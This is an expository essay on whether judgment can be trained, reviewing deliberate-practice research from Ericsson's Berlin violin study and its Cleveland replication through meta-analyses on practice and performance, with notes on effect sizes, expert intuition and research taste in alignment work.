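# Can Judgment Be Trained? Deliberate Practice, Expert Intuition and Research Taste in Alignment

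## What it means to train judgment

Psychologists who study expertise use "judgment" to mean reaching an assessment, prediction or choice that no fixed rule settles. A doctor uses judgment to decide whether a feverish child can go home, a fire commander to decide whether to order a crew out of a burning house, and a researcher to choose a problem to work on for the next year. Such people have often done their work for a decade or more, and the usual assumption is that this experience has made them better at it. Two bodies of research bear on that assumption. One is about deliberate practice, which is roughly training on tasks set by a teacher, with immediate feedback, and the other is about when to trust the quick impressions of experienced people.

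Both face the difficulty of telling good judgment from bad. A typing teacher can count wrong letters, but a doctor's outcomes depend partly on luck. A doctor who sends a child home may have judged well and still see the child get worse, or judged badly and see the child recover. Luck averages out only over many cases. Suppose one person makes the right call 60% of the time and another 50% of the time. If each makes ten decisions, the better judge scores higher only about 59% of the time; otherwise they tie or the worse judge scores higher. With a hundred decisions each, the figure is about 91%. Someone who handles a hundred cases a month can therefore find out fairly soon whether training has helped, while someone who makes three large choices a year will learn very little from outcomes alone.

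### Three claims about practice

"Practice improves judgment" can mean that people get better as they practise, that differences in practice explain why some people are better than others, or that a particular training programme makes people better. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

To show that people improve, a researcher has to measure the same people at least twice, on cases of equal difficulty, and score whether their judgments were right. Even if scores rise, training may not be the cause. People do better the second time partly because they know the test's format. And if an employer sends the worst scorers on a course, they will probably do better next time even if the course is useless, because part of a very bad score is usually bad luck.

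To test whether practice explains differences in skill between people, researchers need to measure how much each of many people has practised and how well each performs. Evidence that people improve with practice is not enough. Suppose twenty learner drivers each take exactly forty hours of lessons and all go from helpless to competent. The lessons helped them enormously, but practice explains none of the differences among them because they all had the same amount. Conversely, a correlation between practice and skill does not by itself show how much practice improves skill. Children who find the piano easy may enjoy it more and so practise more, in which case hours and skill rise together partly because skill led to more practice.

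Only a randomised experiment gives good evidence that a programme causes improvement. The researcher randomly assigns people to the programme or to a comparison group that does something equally time-consuming, then tests everyone in the same way, preferably using examiners who do not know which group each person was in. Random assignment makes the groups roughly equal in talent, motivation and earlier experience. Even a well-run experiment shows only whether that programme improved performance on that test. The programme may work even if practice explains hardly any of the differences between working professionals, for instance because few of them take such a course.

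### Reading a correlation

Evidence about differences between people mostly comes as a correlation, written as *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, someone's score on one measure doesn't help predict their score on the other, at least with a straight line, and at 1 the prediction is perfect. Researchers often square the correlation and call the result the variance explained. Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance of scores from the mean. If practice and performance correlate at .35, the square is .1225, so about 12% of the variance in performance goes with differences in practice.

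The 12% figure describes differences in skill within one group of people, not the share of a person's skill that comes from practice. "Explained" doesn't imply causation either, since the squared correlation is the same whether practice produced the skill, the skill encouraged the practice, or well-off parents paid for both.

A correlation is easier to picture as a probability. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, convert a correlation into the chance that someone above average on one measure is also above average on the other. In their example, fathers' and sons' heights correlate at .40, so a father of above-average height has a 63% chance of having a son of above-average height, compared with 50% if the heights were unrelated. If practice and performance both follow a normal distribution, which puts half of people above average, the same conversion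 gives about 61% at *r* = .35 and about 52% at *r* = .05. Of 500 people with above-average practice, about 307 would also perform above average at *r* = .35, compared with about 258 at *r* = .05.

| Correlation (*r*) | Variance explained | Chance that someone above the median on one measure is above it on the other |
|---|---|---|
| .05 | 0.25% | 52% |
| .14 | 2% | 54% |
| .35 | 12% | 61% |
| .51 | 26% | 67% |
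| .71 | 50% | 75% |

The last column is calculated as 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. This formula treats performance as *r* times practice plus √(1 − *r*²) times everything else, with each in standard units and "everything else" unrelated to practice. On a graph with practice along one axis and everything else along the other, people form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction. Those above the median in practice fill one half of the cloud, and those above the median in performance fill another half, whose edge lies at an angle to the edge of the first. The two halves overlap in a wedge of π/2 + arcsin(*r*) radians, and dividing that by the π radians in a half gives the formula. For positive correlations, the same number is also the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who practised more performs better (Dunlap, 1994, *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to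 Bivariate Normal Correlations*).

Several methodologists dislike the squared figure. Del Giudice (2021) points out that explained variance is in squared units, so 9% looks negligible although the underlying correlation is .30. A correlation of .35 means that someone one standard deviation above average in practice will, on average, be about a third of a standard deviation above average in performance. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call squaring a common mistake and argue that even a correlation of .05, if reliably estimated, may matter before very long, although it explains almost nothing about a single event. A small edge can add up to much more for someone who reads thousands of X-rays than for someone who will choose a dozen projects in a career.

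Measurement error also affects the figure. As *Confused about Effect Sizes?* (2018) explains, random error systematically lowers correlations, and with them the variance explained. If practice and performance truly correlate at .50, but only 70% of the variance in each set of recorded scores reflects real differences, the measured correlation will be about .35, and the variance explained will drop from 25% to 12%. People's memories of how many hours they practised ten years ago contain plenty of random error. Selecting results for statistical significance has the opposite effect, making estimates too high. A single percentage for what practice explains therefore needs a range and an account of how researchers measured practice and performance.

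### Intuition as recognition

Much expert judgment is intuitive, which to psychologists means that it comes quickly and without conscious reasoning. Most of the field starts from Herbert Simon's account. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Simon (1992) wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." He imagines a friend asking a gifted cook how long a dish should stay in the oven. She answers promptly, then adds that she has no systematic rules and goes by intuition and experience. In Simon's view, she has described the process correctly, because a cue in the situation gives her access to information in memory that contains the answer.

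Simon modelled this with rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that", which programmers call productions. A doctor notices certain symptoms and thinks of a diagnosis, or of a further test that is needed. The diagnosis then brings to mind the prognosis and the usual treatments. In this model, an expert's knowledge is like an encyclopedia with a very good index. Most people experience this kind of recognition when they meet a friend in the street. They recognise her at once, but could not describe her face well enough for a stranger to pick her out of a crowd.

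If Simon is right, training intuition means building up a large stock of cases in memory, each with its telling features linked to the right response. Experts may be poor instructors, since they can't inspect the features that trigger their recognition. Simon's account also treats intuition and analysis as compatible. A chess master playing many weaker opponents at once relies almost entirely on recognition, yet Simon estimates that the master plays only a little worse than in a tournament, where there is time to calculate ahead.

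Recognition can also produce the wrong answer. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, adopt Simon's sentence as their definition of skilled intuition and compare an expert's insight to hearing tiredness in a familiar voice on the telephone. But they note that a mistaken intuition feels the same as a sound one. Confidence is therefore weak evidence that an intuition is right, and they suggest checking instead whether the person worked in an environment regular enough to learn from and had a fair chance to learn.

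### Accuracy, calibration and feedback

Accuracy is how often, or how closely, a judgment matches what turns out to be true. Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. A person can have one without the other. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A quiz player who gets nine answers in ten right, but always claims to be 60% sure, is accurate but badly calibrated. Training can improve one without the other, so a study that measures only confidence, or only the number of right answers, is incomplete.

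Feedback is whatever a person learns afterwards about a judgment, and it is valid when it reflects whether the judgment was right. A cook who tastes the soup gets valid feedback on the salt, but one who relies on guests too polite to complain could oversalt for years despite getting feedback after every meal. Feedback may also be true but incomplete. A manager sees how the people she hires turn out, but she rarely finds out whether someone she rejected would have been good. Delayed feedback is harder to learn from because the person may have forgotten the reasons for the choice, and other events in the meantime may have affected the result.

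### Transfer, surrogate tasks and research taste

When the real work gives poor feedback, people can practise on a surrogate task, which stands in for the real one because it is cheaper, safer or quicker to give a result. A learner driver's first lesson in an empty car park is an example. Such practice is useful only if it produces transfer, meaning that gains on the practised task carry over to other tasks. Transfer is near when the tasks are similar, as when someone who has learned to park a small car parks a van more easily than a beginner would. It is far when the tasks have little in common, as when someone does crosswords in the hope of remembering appointments. People who sell training often promise far transfer but test for near transfer, so it matters which of the two a study measured.

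The same problem comes up for research taste, the judgment by which a researcher chooses problems, approaches and experiments. The Alignment Forum's *Research Taste* page defines it as an intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry, which fits Simon's account if researchers do recognise promising problems by their resemblance to earlier ones. Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, uses the term more narrowly, for the ability to choose good problems. He says this ability is hard to develop because properly testing one idea often takes months, so a researcher learns how only a few choices turned out each year. He proposes quicker substitutes, such as having a mentor rate a list of ideas, but grants that these usually give poorer information than finishing the project would. In the terms above, the mentor's rating is feedback on a surrogate task, and it is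 valid only to the extent that the mentor's own taste is good.

Alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, depends heavily on such choices. Its researchers face a further problem beyond Olah's few verdicts a year. Some of the systems they most want to make safe do not exist yet, so a project can succeed on today's models without showing that it was the right project. This is why they are interested in how violinists, fire commanders and surgeons learn, and in whether anyone has trained judgment faster than by waiting for results.

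## Violin students and the definition of deliberate practice

The term "deliberate practice" comes from a study of violin students in West Berlin. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) asked whether practice still accounts for differences in skill among very good performers. They chose music because its teachers have well-established methods and its students practise on a regular schedule, which makes their hours easier to count.

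Professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin named 14 violin students who might have careers as international soloists. Ten of them took part, and the researchers called this group the "best" violinists. They also picked ten "good" violinists from the same department, matched for age and sex, and ten more from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and whose students were likely to become teachers. The 30 students were 23 on average and had started playing at about eight.

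Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin. The researchers multiplied each estimate by the number of weeks in a year and added up the results. By age 18, the best violinists had practised for 7,410 hours on average, the good ones for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. By age 20, according to The New York Times, the averages were over 10,000, just under 8,000 and under 5,000.

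Nobody had recorded these hours at the time, so the totals depend on memory. As a partial check, the students kept a diary for a week, accounting for every quarter of an hour. They overestimated their typical week's practice by about five hours, apparently because they gave the amount they aimed for. But the overestimate was similar in all three groups, and estimates and diaries correlated at .74. This supports their estimates of current practice more than it supports a 23-year-old's memory of practising at the age of nine. The diaries also showed the best and good groups practising equally, at about 24 hours a week, compared with nine for the future teachers. The evidence for a gap in practice between the best and the good students therefore came entirely from their memories of earlier years.

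Ericsson and his co-authors concluded that differences in final performance "can largely be accounted for" by past and current practice. They rejected any important role for innate ability, apart from height and body size in some sports. Comparing three groups of students can't establish either claim, because talented children may also practise more. The authors mentioned this possibility and said they had not designed their studies to address it.

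### The 10,000-hour rule

Malcolm Gladwell made the best group's average famous in *Outliers* (2008), where he called ten thousand hours "the magic number for true expertise". Ericsson disliked the rule. He pointed out in a 2012 open letter, which the journalist David Epstein quotes in *Remembering the "Father of the 10,000-hours rule"* (2020), that 10,000 was only an average and that most of the best violinists had practised substantially less by age 20.

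The violin students were not yet finished performers at 20. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, put the practice needed to win an international piano competition at around 25,000 hours. They also complain that Gladwell never mentioned deliberate practice and counted public performances and paid work towards his total. Gladwell has since written, as Smithsonian Magazine reported, that practice is not enough for success.

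Practice hours also varied widely within the best group. In 2014 Ericsson published a 95% interval for that group's hours by age 18, which ran from 2,894 to 11,926. The good group's average of 5,301 is well inside that interval, so some of the best violinists had probably practised less than some of the good ones. Macnamara and Maitra (2019) point this out in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, which reports their Cleveland replication of the study.

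Many more hours of practice may not make a musician better. Ericsson and Harwell describe a comparison of young expert pianists, who had practised alone for about 18,000 hours, with older professionals, who had done about 58,000. The older pianists played no better. Ageing may be part of the reason, but Ericsson and Harwell attribute the result mainly to the kind of practice. After leaving the academy, the professionals no longer had a teacher pushing them to improve, and they spent much of their practice maintaining the skill they already had.

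### Four criteria and one practice session

Ericsson and Harwell give four criteria for deliberate practice:

1. A well-qualified teacher trains the student individually, picking something the student can improve before the next lesson and a technique that is known to work.
2. The teacher explains the goal, and the student can hold it in mind while practising.
3. The exercise gives immediate feedback on each attempt.
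4. The student can try again repeatedly, revising each attempt to get closer to the goal.

Suppose a violin student keeps landing flat when her left hand jumps to a high E. Her teacher notices this in the weekly lesson and thinks she can fix it in a week. He tells her to play only the two notes on either side of the jump, slowly, and to compare the upper one with the open E string, an octave lower. At home she plays the open string and hums the high note so that she knows her target. She jumps, hears at once that she is flat, and realises that her thumb stayed behind. On the next attempt she moves the thumb with the hand and lands slightly sharp. She changes something each time, and after thirty attempts she is usually in tune and can put back the rest of the bar. At the next lesson the teacher listens to the whole passage, perhaps catches a fault she has missed, and sets a new exercise.

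Feedback is useless without the second criterion. Ericsson and Harwell cite a study of children aged seven to nine who were filmed practising alone. The children heard every wrong note but couldn't recognise it as a mistake, because they had no clear idea of the right one to compare it with. They played the piece through a few times and hardly improved.

In the 1993 paper, Ericsson and his co-authors added that deliberate practice is hard work and not enjoyable in itself. The students' ratings supported only the first claim. They gave practising alone 8.0 out of 10 for effort, well above the average activity. They gave it 7.2 for pleasure, less than playing for fun but slightly more than the average of 6.5 for all the activities they rated, which included chamber music and shopping.

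If the same student had no regular teacher, she might notice the flat note herself and invent a similar exercise. Ericsson and Harwell call this purposeful practice. It includes a goal, feedback and repetition, and it may work well, but she could miss the fault or choose a poor way to fix it. Much of chess players' solitary study is purposeful practice, though these players seldom go entirely without teaching, since they read books and occasionally talk to a coach.

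Naive practice is simply doing the activity, such as playing tennis with friends or handling work as it comes in. It gives few chances to work on a weakness. In the 1993 paper's baseball example, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, of which one or two test a particular weakness, but can face several hundred in the same time with a dedicated pitcher. Mistakes at work also have serious consequences, so people stick to methods they trust.

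Experienced workers can therefore stay well below what they are capable of. Ericsson and his co-authors cite an old study in which typesetters with about ten years' experience improved their output by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks after their employer introduced a bonus. Some of the gain may have come from extra effort rather than new skill, but either way ten years on the job had not brought them near their limit.

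### The Cleveland replication

Macnamara and Maitra spent four years recruiting 39 violin students, in three groups of 13. Professors at the Cleveland Institute of Music, a leading conservatory, nominated the best and the good violinists. The less accomplished group came from the music department of the neighbouring Case Western Reserve University, which had lower admission standards.

Macnamara and Maitra's main change was to the interviews. The Berlin researchers had told students the purpose of the study, and did not report hiding students' groups from the interviewers. A student who knows the theory may remember more practice, and an interviewer who expects a high number may encourage one. In Cleveland, the interviewers did not know which group a student was in, and the students did not know the study's purpose or that there were groups. The Cleveland researchers also preregistered their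 hypotheses and analyses, filing them publicly before looking at the data, and the journal accepted the paper before seeing the results.

| Average hours by age 18 | Berlin, practice alone | Cleveland, practice alone | Cleveland, teacher-designed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 | 6,251 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 | 6,821 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 | 2,799 |

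As in Berlin, the less accomplished students had practised far less than the others. But the best students averaged about 1,600 hours less than the good ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and most of them had practised less than the good group's average. By age 20 both groups averaged more than 10,000 hours, so reaching that total did not distinguish the best students from the good ones.

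These averages are imprecise because each group had only 13 students. Based on the published figures, the best students' true average could plausibly be from about 5,200 hours below the good students' to about 2,000 hours above it. In Berlin, the best group averaged 2,109 hours more than the good group, which is just outside that range.

Macnamara and Maitra report that practice alone explained 26% of the variance in performance, compared with 48% in the original. An effect of 26% is still substantial, equivalent to a correlation of about .51, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that practice largely accounts for the differences. The drop from 48% to 26% is less certain, because the two figures come from different comparisons. The 48% compares the future teachers with the other two groups combined, while the 26% compares all three groups separately. The test statistics in the 1993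 paper give a three-group figure of about 38% for Berlin, which falls within the 95% confidence interval for the Cleveland estimate (3% to 44%). The overlap between the best and the good students is therefore better evidence against the 1993 claim than the drop in variance explained.

The Cleveland students may also have been more advanced. They had successfully entered 8.4 competitions on average, compared with 1.2 for the Berlin students. Macnamara and Maitra suggest that practice may explain less of the difference between musicians at higher levels of skill, as seems to be the case among elite athletes.

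### Whether a teacher is required

The 1993 paper defines deliberate practice as the activities a teacher designs for a student to do between lessons. But the researchers measured all solitary practice without asking who had designed it. Macnamara and Maitra measured both solitary and teacher-designed practice, and could find no earlier study that had counted only the latter. Teacher-designed practice explained 23% of the variance in performance, about the same as solitary practice. The students rated it slightly less relevant to their improvement, at 9.4 out of 10 compared with 9.9 for solitary practice.

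Macnamara and Maitra conclude that there is no evidence that teacher-designed exercises work better than those players design for themselves. This fairly describes conservatory students, but it doesn't show that people can do without teachers. The totals for the two kinds of practice correlated at .72, so the study could hardly separate their effects. The students had also had about five violin teachers each, on average, and the exercises they invented presumably owed a lot to what those teachers had taught them. To learn what a teacher adds, researchers would have to compare these students with people who had practised just as hard without a teacher.

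Ericsson's definitions of deliberate practice varied. Macnamara and Maitra list six passages from papers he wrote or co-wrote. In those from 1996, 2000 and 2015, a teacher designs or supervises the practice. In one from 1998 and two from 2007, the performers can design it themselves. The 1996 and 1998 passages are both presented as reports of what the 1993 paper had said.

They also describe how Ericsson changed his account of a 2007 study of expert Scrabble players that he co-wrote. In it, he and his colleagues wrote that the players' study activities were the ones that best fitted the theoretical description of deliberate practice. After critics included the study in a pooled analysis that found a smaller role for practice, he argued that the same activities violated the original definition. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, list further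 inconsistencies and ask whether the theory can be tested at all. If its defenders can decide after seeing a result whether the practice was deliberate, no result can count against the theory.

Ericsson replied in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020) that his critics had misread the concept, and he supported each of five criteria with quotations from the 1993 paper. Critics had relied on one sentence that calls deliberate practice a highly structured activity aimed at improvement, but Ericsson and Harwell say it no more defines the concept than "a dog is an animal" defines a dog. On measuring solitary practice, Ericsson argued in *Summing Up Hours of Any Type of Practice* (2016) that much of what advanced musicians do when they practise alone is teacher-guided. He and Harwell accept some blame for the confusion, because the 1993 paper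 introduced only one new term and gave no name to useful practice that didn't qualify as deliberate practice.

Ericsson has the better case on the 1993 text, because the passage that introduces the term states that the teacher designs the activities. But this doesn't explain why he later wrote that performers could design them, or why the Scrabble players' practice counted as deliberate practice in one paper and not in another.

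The strict definition also leaves the theory with very little evidence. Ericsson and Harwell reviewed the studies in the critics' pooled analyses and found that very few of the practice activities met all four criteria. The definition also affects how much practice seems to explain across fields. Practice accounts for 14% of the variance under the critics' broad definition and 29% in Ericsson and Harwell's reanalysis, which includes purposeful practice but drops many of the studies.

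In many occupations, deliberate practice is possible only if the definition doesn't require a teacher. Under the strict definition, a field needs teachers whose methods are known to work, which means that someone must already have measured performance well enough to find out which methods produce better performers. Violin teachers have had centuries to do this. Epstein notes that Ericsson accepted in *Peak*, a popular book he co-wrote, that many jobs "don't qualify", including those of managers, teachers, engineers and consultants. If performers can design their own exercises, an engineer could practise deliberately without such a teacher, as long as she found a task that gave her clear feedback.

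Under Ericsson and Harwell's definitions, she can do the same thing and call it purposeful practice. But she has no teacher to tell her whether she is practising the right thing, so results from conservatories, where students have one, are weaker evidence that her practice will work. A field that wants deliberate practice in the strict sense would first have to find out which of its methods work and train people to teach them, as some psychotherapists have tried to do.

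## Practice hours and performance in the professions

Most research on practice is about musicians, chess players and athletes. The few studies that counted practice hours in other jobs found almost no relation between those hours and job performance. The best-known evidence is *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014), a meta-analysis that pools the results of many earlier studies. It found that practice explained less than 1% of the variance in professional performance, compared with about a quarter in games such as chess.

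The 1% figure is weak evidence that practice can't improve professional judgment, because it comes from very little data and describes differences between people, not how much training can help them. If practice couldn't improve judgment, there would be little point in looking for better ways to train it.

### The pooled results

Macnamara and her co-authors screened 9,331 articles and kept 88 studies, which gave them 157 correlations from 11,135 people. They included studies that measured people's skill, measured the hours people put into something "interpretable as deliberate practice", and cited at least one of Ericsson's papers on the subject. This definition is broad enough to include the hours that nursing students spent in lectures and footballers spent training with their team, as well as solitary practice.

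Practice and performance correlated at .35 on average, so practice explained 12% of the variance in performance. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald corrected the results in *Corrigendum* (2018), and papers from both sides of the dispute now give 14%. Hambrick and colleagues list the corrected figure for each field.

| Field | Correlations | People | Variance explained, original | Variance explained, corrected |
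|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | under 1% | 1% |
| All | 157 | 11,135 | 12% | 14% |

Only 10 of the 157 correlations were negative, and the analysis found no sign that weak results had gone unpublished. But the studies' results differed far more than chance would explain, so the overall 14% is an average of very different situations.

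In the original figures, practice explained more of the variance in performance when the task was more predictable, meaning that the situation could change less while someone was planning and acting, and fewer actions were possible. It explained 24% in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an in-flight emergency. Macnamara and colleagues had expected this order. Predictability may help explain the low figure for professions, since much professional work is unpredictable, but runners and pilots differ in many other ways too.

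The results also depended on how researchers measured practice. Practice explained 20% of the variance in performance when people recalled their hours in interviews, 12% when they answered questionnaires, and only 5% when people or computers logged the hours as they happened. Random errors in memory lower correlations, so they should have made the logs produce the highest figure. The opposite result suggests that memory is biased, perhaps because successful people remember practicing more than they did. Researchers may also have used logs mainly in fields where practice matters less.

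Even in chess, where practice predicts skill fairly well, it leaves much of the difference between players unexplained. In a 2007 study that Hambrick and colleagues describe, Gobet and Campitelli surveyed 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires and found that practice hours correlated at .42 with players' ratings. The players who became masters all needed at least 3,016 hours of practice, and as many as 23,608. Hambrick and colleagues conclude that factors other than practice must also matter. Ericsson and Harwell, who quote the range for solitary practice alone (1,612 to 14,196 hours), think part of the spread comes from periods when a player mostly played socially and rarely studied. Both explanations could be true.

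### Seven correlations from four jobs

The figure for professions comes from computer programmers, military pilots, soccer referees and insurance salespeople, and doesn't cover doctors, managers or scientists. The average correlation was .05, with a *p*-value of .62, which means that if the true average were zero, a result at least this far from zero would turn up 62% of the time.

These two numbers give a rough margin of error. A *p*-value of .62 corresponds to an estimate about half a standard error from zero, so the standard error is about .10. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the range is roughly −.15 to .25. At the bottom of that range, people who practised more would be slightly worse at their jobs. At the top, practice would explain about 6% of the variance, and someone with above-average practice would have a 58% chance of above-average performance. The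 corrected figure of 1% implies a correlation of about .10. If its standard error is similar, its range is about −.10 to .30.

Practice hours therefore seem to predict performance less well in these four jobs than in games or music, where the original correlations were .51 and .46. But the data don't show whether the professions differ from education, where the correlation was .21, and they don't rule out a modest effect that would be worth having over a career of many decisions.

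Three of the seven correlations also come from one study of soccer referees, by Catteeuw and colleagues. According to Ericsson and Harwell, the referees' practice hours covered many kinds of activity, and Catteeuw and colleagues themselves remarked that most of it was irrelevant to making accurate calls. They recommended looking for ways to practise decisions outside matches. Nearly half of the evidence on professions is therefore about people who had hardly practised the judgment being measured.

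### Why hours may predict so little

Macnamara and colleagues excluded experiments that compared people who were given training with people who weren't. A hospital therefore can't use the 1% figure to judge whether a particular course would make its doctors better at diagnosis. Trials of training, such as those with psychotherapists, are the right evidence for that.

Total hours also mix useful and useless practice. Ericsson and Harwell describe a study in which state-level athletes had spent nearly twice as many hours watching their sport on television as international athletes had. The international athletes had spent eight times as many hours being coached individually. Macnamara and colleagues combined all the activities into one measure, which hides this difference. For some kinds of training, time is the wrong measure. An athlete building explosive strength can make only a few near-maximal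 efforts before her muscles tire, so intensity matters more than the length of the session.

Selection lowers correlations too. Suppose practice and performance correlate at .50 among everyone who trains for a job, so that practice explains 25% of the variance, but only the best tenth stay in it. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of performance among those who stay is about 0.41 of what it was, and the correlation becomes

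.50 × 0.41 / √(1 − .50² + .50² × 0.41²) ≈ .23.

Practice now explains about 5% of the variance, although it helped each of these people as much as before. Those who reached the top tenth with little practice must have had another advantage, such as talent or a good teacher, which makes up for much of the practice they missed. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. Real employers select less strictly and less accurately, so the drop would usually be smaller.

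Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick pooled sports studies in 2016 and found that practice explained 18% of the variance in performance overall, but only 1% among athletes at national level or above. *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016) defends the 18% figure against Ericsson's criticism. Ericsson and Harwell argue that severe restriction of range would produce a figure as low as 1%, and the arithmetic supports them. If practice explains 18% of the variance among all athletes, the same formula gives about 2% among the top 1% of athletes. But, as Hambrick and colleagues point out, Ericsson and his co-authors claimed in 1993 that practice was closely related to performance "even among elite performers". The 1% figure contradicts that claim, whatever its cause.

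Ericsson and Harwell are less careful about selection when they discuss talent. They cite a meta-analysis in which cognitive ability scores correlated with chess skill among weaker players but not significantly among strong ones, and they take this as evidence that acquired skill gradually replaces general ability. But strong players are also a selected group. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* notes that other researchers have challenged such findings because a sample of experts leaves out much of the variation in ability. If range restriction can hide the effect of practice among the best performers, it can also hide the effect of talent.

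Random measurement error is a much weaker explanation for the low correlation in the professions. If 80% of the variance in each measure reflected real differences (a reliability of .80), correcting for the error would raise a correlation of .05 only to about .06.

### Ericsson and Harwell's reanalysis

Ericsson and Harwell went back to the 157 correlations, removed three duplicates, and applied three criteria to the rest:

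1. The measure of performance had to capture a skill that people could show repeatedly, which ruled out course grades and coaches' ratings.
2. People had to be practising in order to improve that particular skill.
3. They had to practise alone or with individual coaching.

Only 14 correlations met all three criteria. Five came from games, five from sports, three from music, one from a spelling competition and none from the professions. The average correlation was .54, so practice explained 29% of the variance in performance, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 40%.

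It is reasonable to require that practice match the skill being measured. In one study of 16 musicians, hours of practice towards becoming a soloist had no significant relation to how well they sight-read unfamiliar music (*r* = .32). Hours spent accompanying others, which requires a lot of sight-reading, correlated with sight-reading performance at .63. A test of whether practice improves sight-reading should therefore count the hours spent accompanying. Leaving out the referees is reasonable for the same reason.

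The case for dropping group practice is weaker. Ericsson and Harwell argue from their definition that it must be less effective, but the 2014 data give little support for this. When Macnamara and colleagues analyzed solitary practice alone, it explained 11% of the variance, about the same as all practice combined.

Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson changed his criteria again. In 2014 he rejected 87 of the 88 studies, partly because he wanted evidence that a teacher had supervised all or most of the practice. In 2019 he and Harwell required only that a study describe individual sessions with a teacher. As a result, seven of the eight correlations they classed as deliberate practice came from studies that Ericsson had earlier rejected. Ericsson and Harwell also knew the results when they set the new criteria. The criteria may still be right, but with so few correlations left, a few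 decisions could change the average substantially.

The reanalysis also gave little sign that having a teacher matters. Practice under a teacher or coach correlated at .56 with performance and purposeful practice without one at .51, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the eight studies with separate figures for naive practice, it correlated at .39, compared with .51 for the better kinds. The small difference between practising with and without a teacher is mildly encouraging for people whose jobs have no established teachers, though a chess or darts player practising alone at least has a clear score to aim at.

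Ericsson and Harwell then corrected for measurement error, which raised the figure from 29% to 61%. The method is to divide the correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together. They assumed .60 for practice and .80 for performance:

.54 / √(.60 × .80) ≈ .78, and .78² ≈ 61%.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Hambrick and colleagues note that Ericsson's earlier papers had put the reliability of practice estimates at .70 to .80 or higher. If both measures have a reliability of .80, practice explains 46% of the variance. At .90 it explains 36%, and at .60 it explains 81%. Ericsson and Harwell chose a lower figure because people are trying to remember what they did many years ago. In one study, athletes' estimates of their practice correlated at only .59 with their parents' estimates.

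The formula also assumes that the errors are random. If the best performers exaggerate their practice more than others do, the original correlation is already too high, and the correction inflates it further. The gap between interviews and logs is a reason to suspect that they do. The 61% is therefore best read as what practice would explain under favourable assumptions. The reanalysis gives no estimate for the professions.

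### Nobel laureates and selection on success

A more recent review does include scientists. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, including Hambrick and Macnamara, 2025) drew on 19 datasets covering 34,839 adult performers of international rank, among them Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and leading chess players. It compared the very best performers with those just below them, a comparison that earlier research had mostly neglected.

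World-class athletes had started their main sport later than national-class athletes, practised it less, and practised other sports more. This agrees with *What Makes a Champion?*, an earlier meta-analysis of 6,096 athletes. The datasets on scientists did not include hours of practice, so the evidence there is about breadth and early progress. One dataset covered 45 German Nobel laureates and 307 winners of the country's highest science award. The laureates had more experience of other disciplines and of work outside science. They were also less likely to have held a scholarship as students, and took longer to become full professors. Another dataset covered 330 laureates in physics and chemistry and 1,595 nominees who never won. The future laureates' early work ranked lower for citations than the nominees' did.

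Güllich and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. People who try several fields may be more likely to find one that suits them, may become better at learning, and may be less likely to burn out or get injured. The researchers recommend that teachers and coaches encourage young people to practise several disciplines before settling on one.

The advice assumes that breadth and a slow start helped these people succeed, but selection could produce the same pattern. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) makes this objection by noting that short players seem to do well in the NBA. Being short doesn't help anyone play basketball, but the few short men who reach the NBA have to be exceptionally good at something else.

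Suppose that 1,000 children take up a sport and 100 of them are early stars. As adults they end up like this:

| | World-class | National-class | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 early stars | 5 | 20 | 75 |
| 900 other children | 9 | 18 | 873 |

An early star has a 5% chance of becoming world-class, compared with 1% for any other child. But only 5 of the 14 world-class adults (36%) were early stars, compared with 20 of the 38 national-class adults (53%). A researcher who studied only these 52 adults might wrongly conclude that early success is a handicap. In this example, early success improves a child's chances of reaching either level, but it improves the chances of becoming national-class more.

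In Güllich and colleagues' figures, more than 70% of international-level adult athletes had never competed at that level as juniors. But the odds of reaching international senior championships were about 49 times higher for athletes who had reached the junior ones than for everyone else. Athletes who competed internationally as juniors are a minority of the adult elite mainly because there are so few of them.

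The paper considers two statistical objections, restriction of range and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones), and argues that neither would explain why the association between early and later performance turns negative among the best performers. This argument has some merit, because in a simple model where adult performance alone decides who counts as elite, selection would shrink a positive association but not reverse it.

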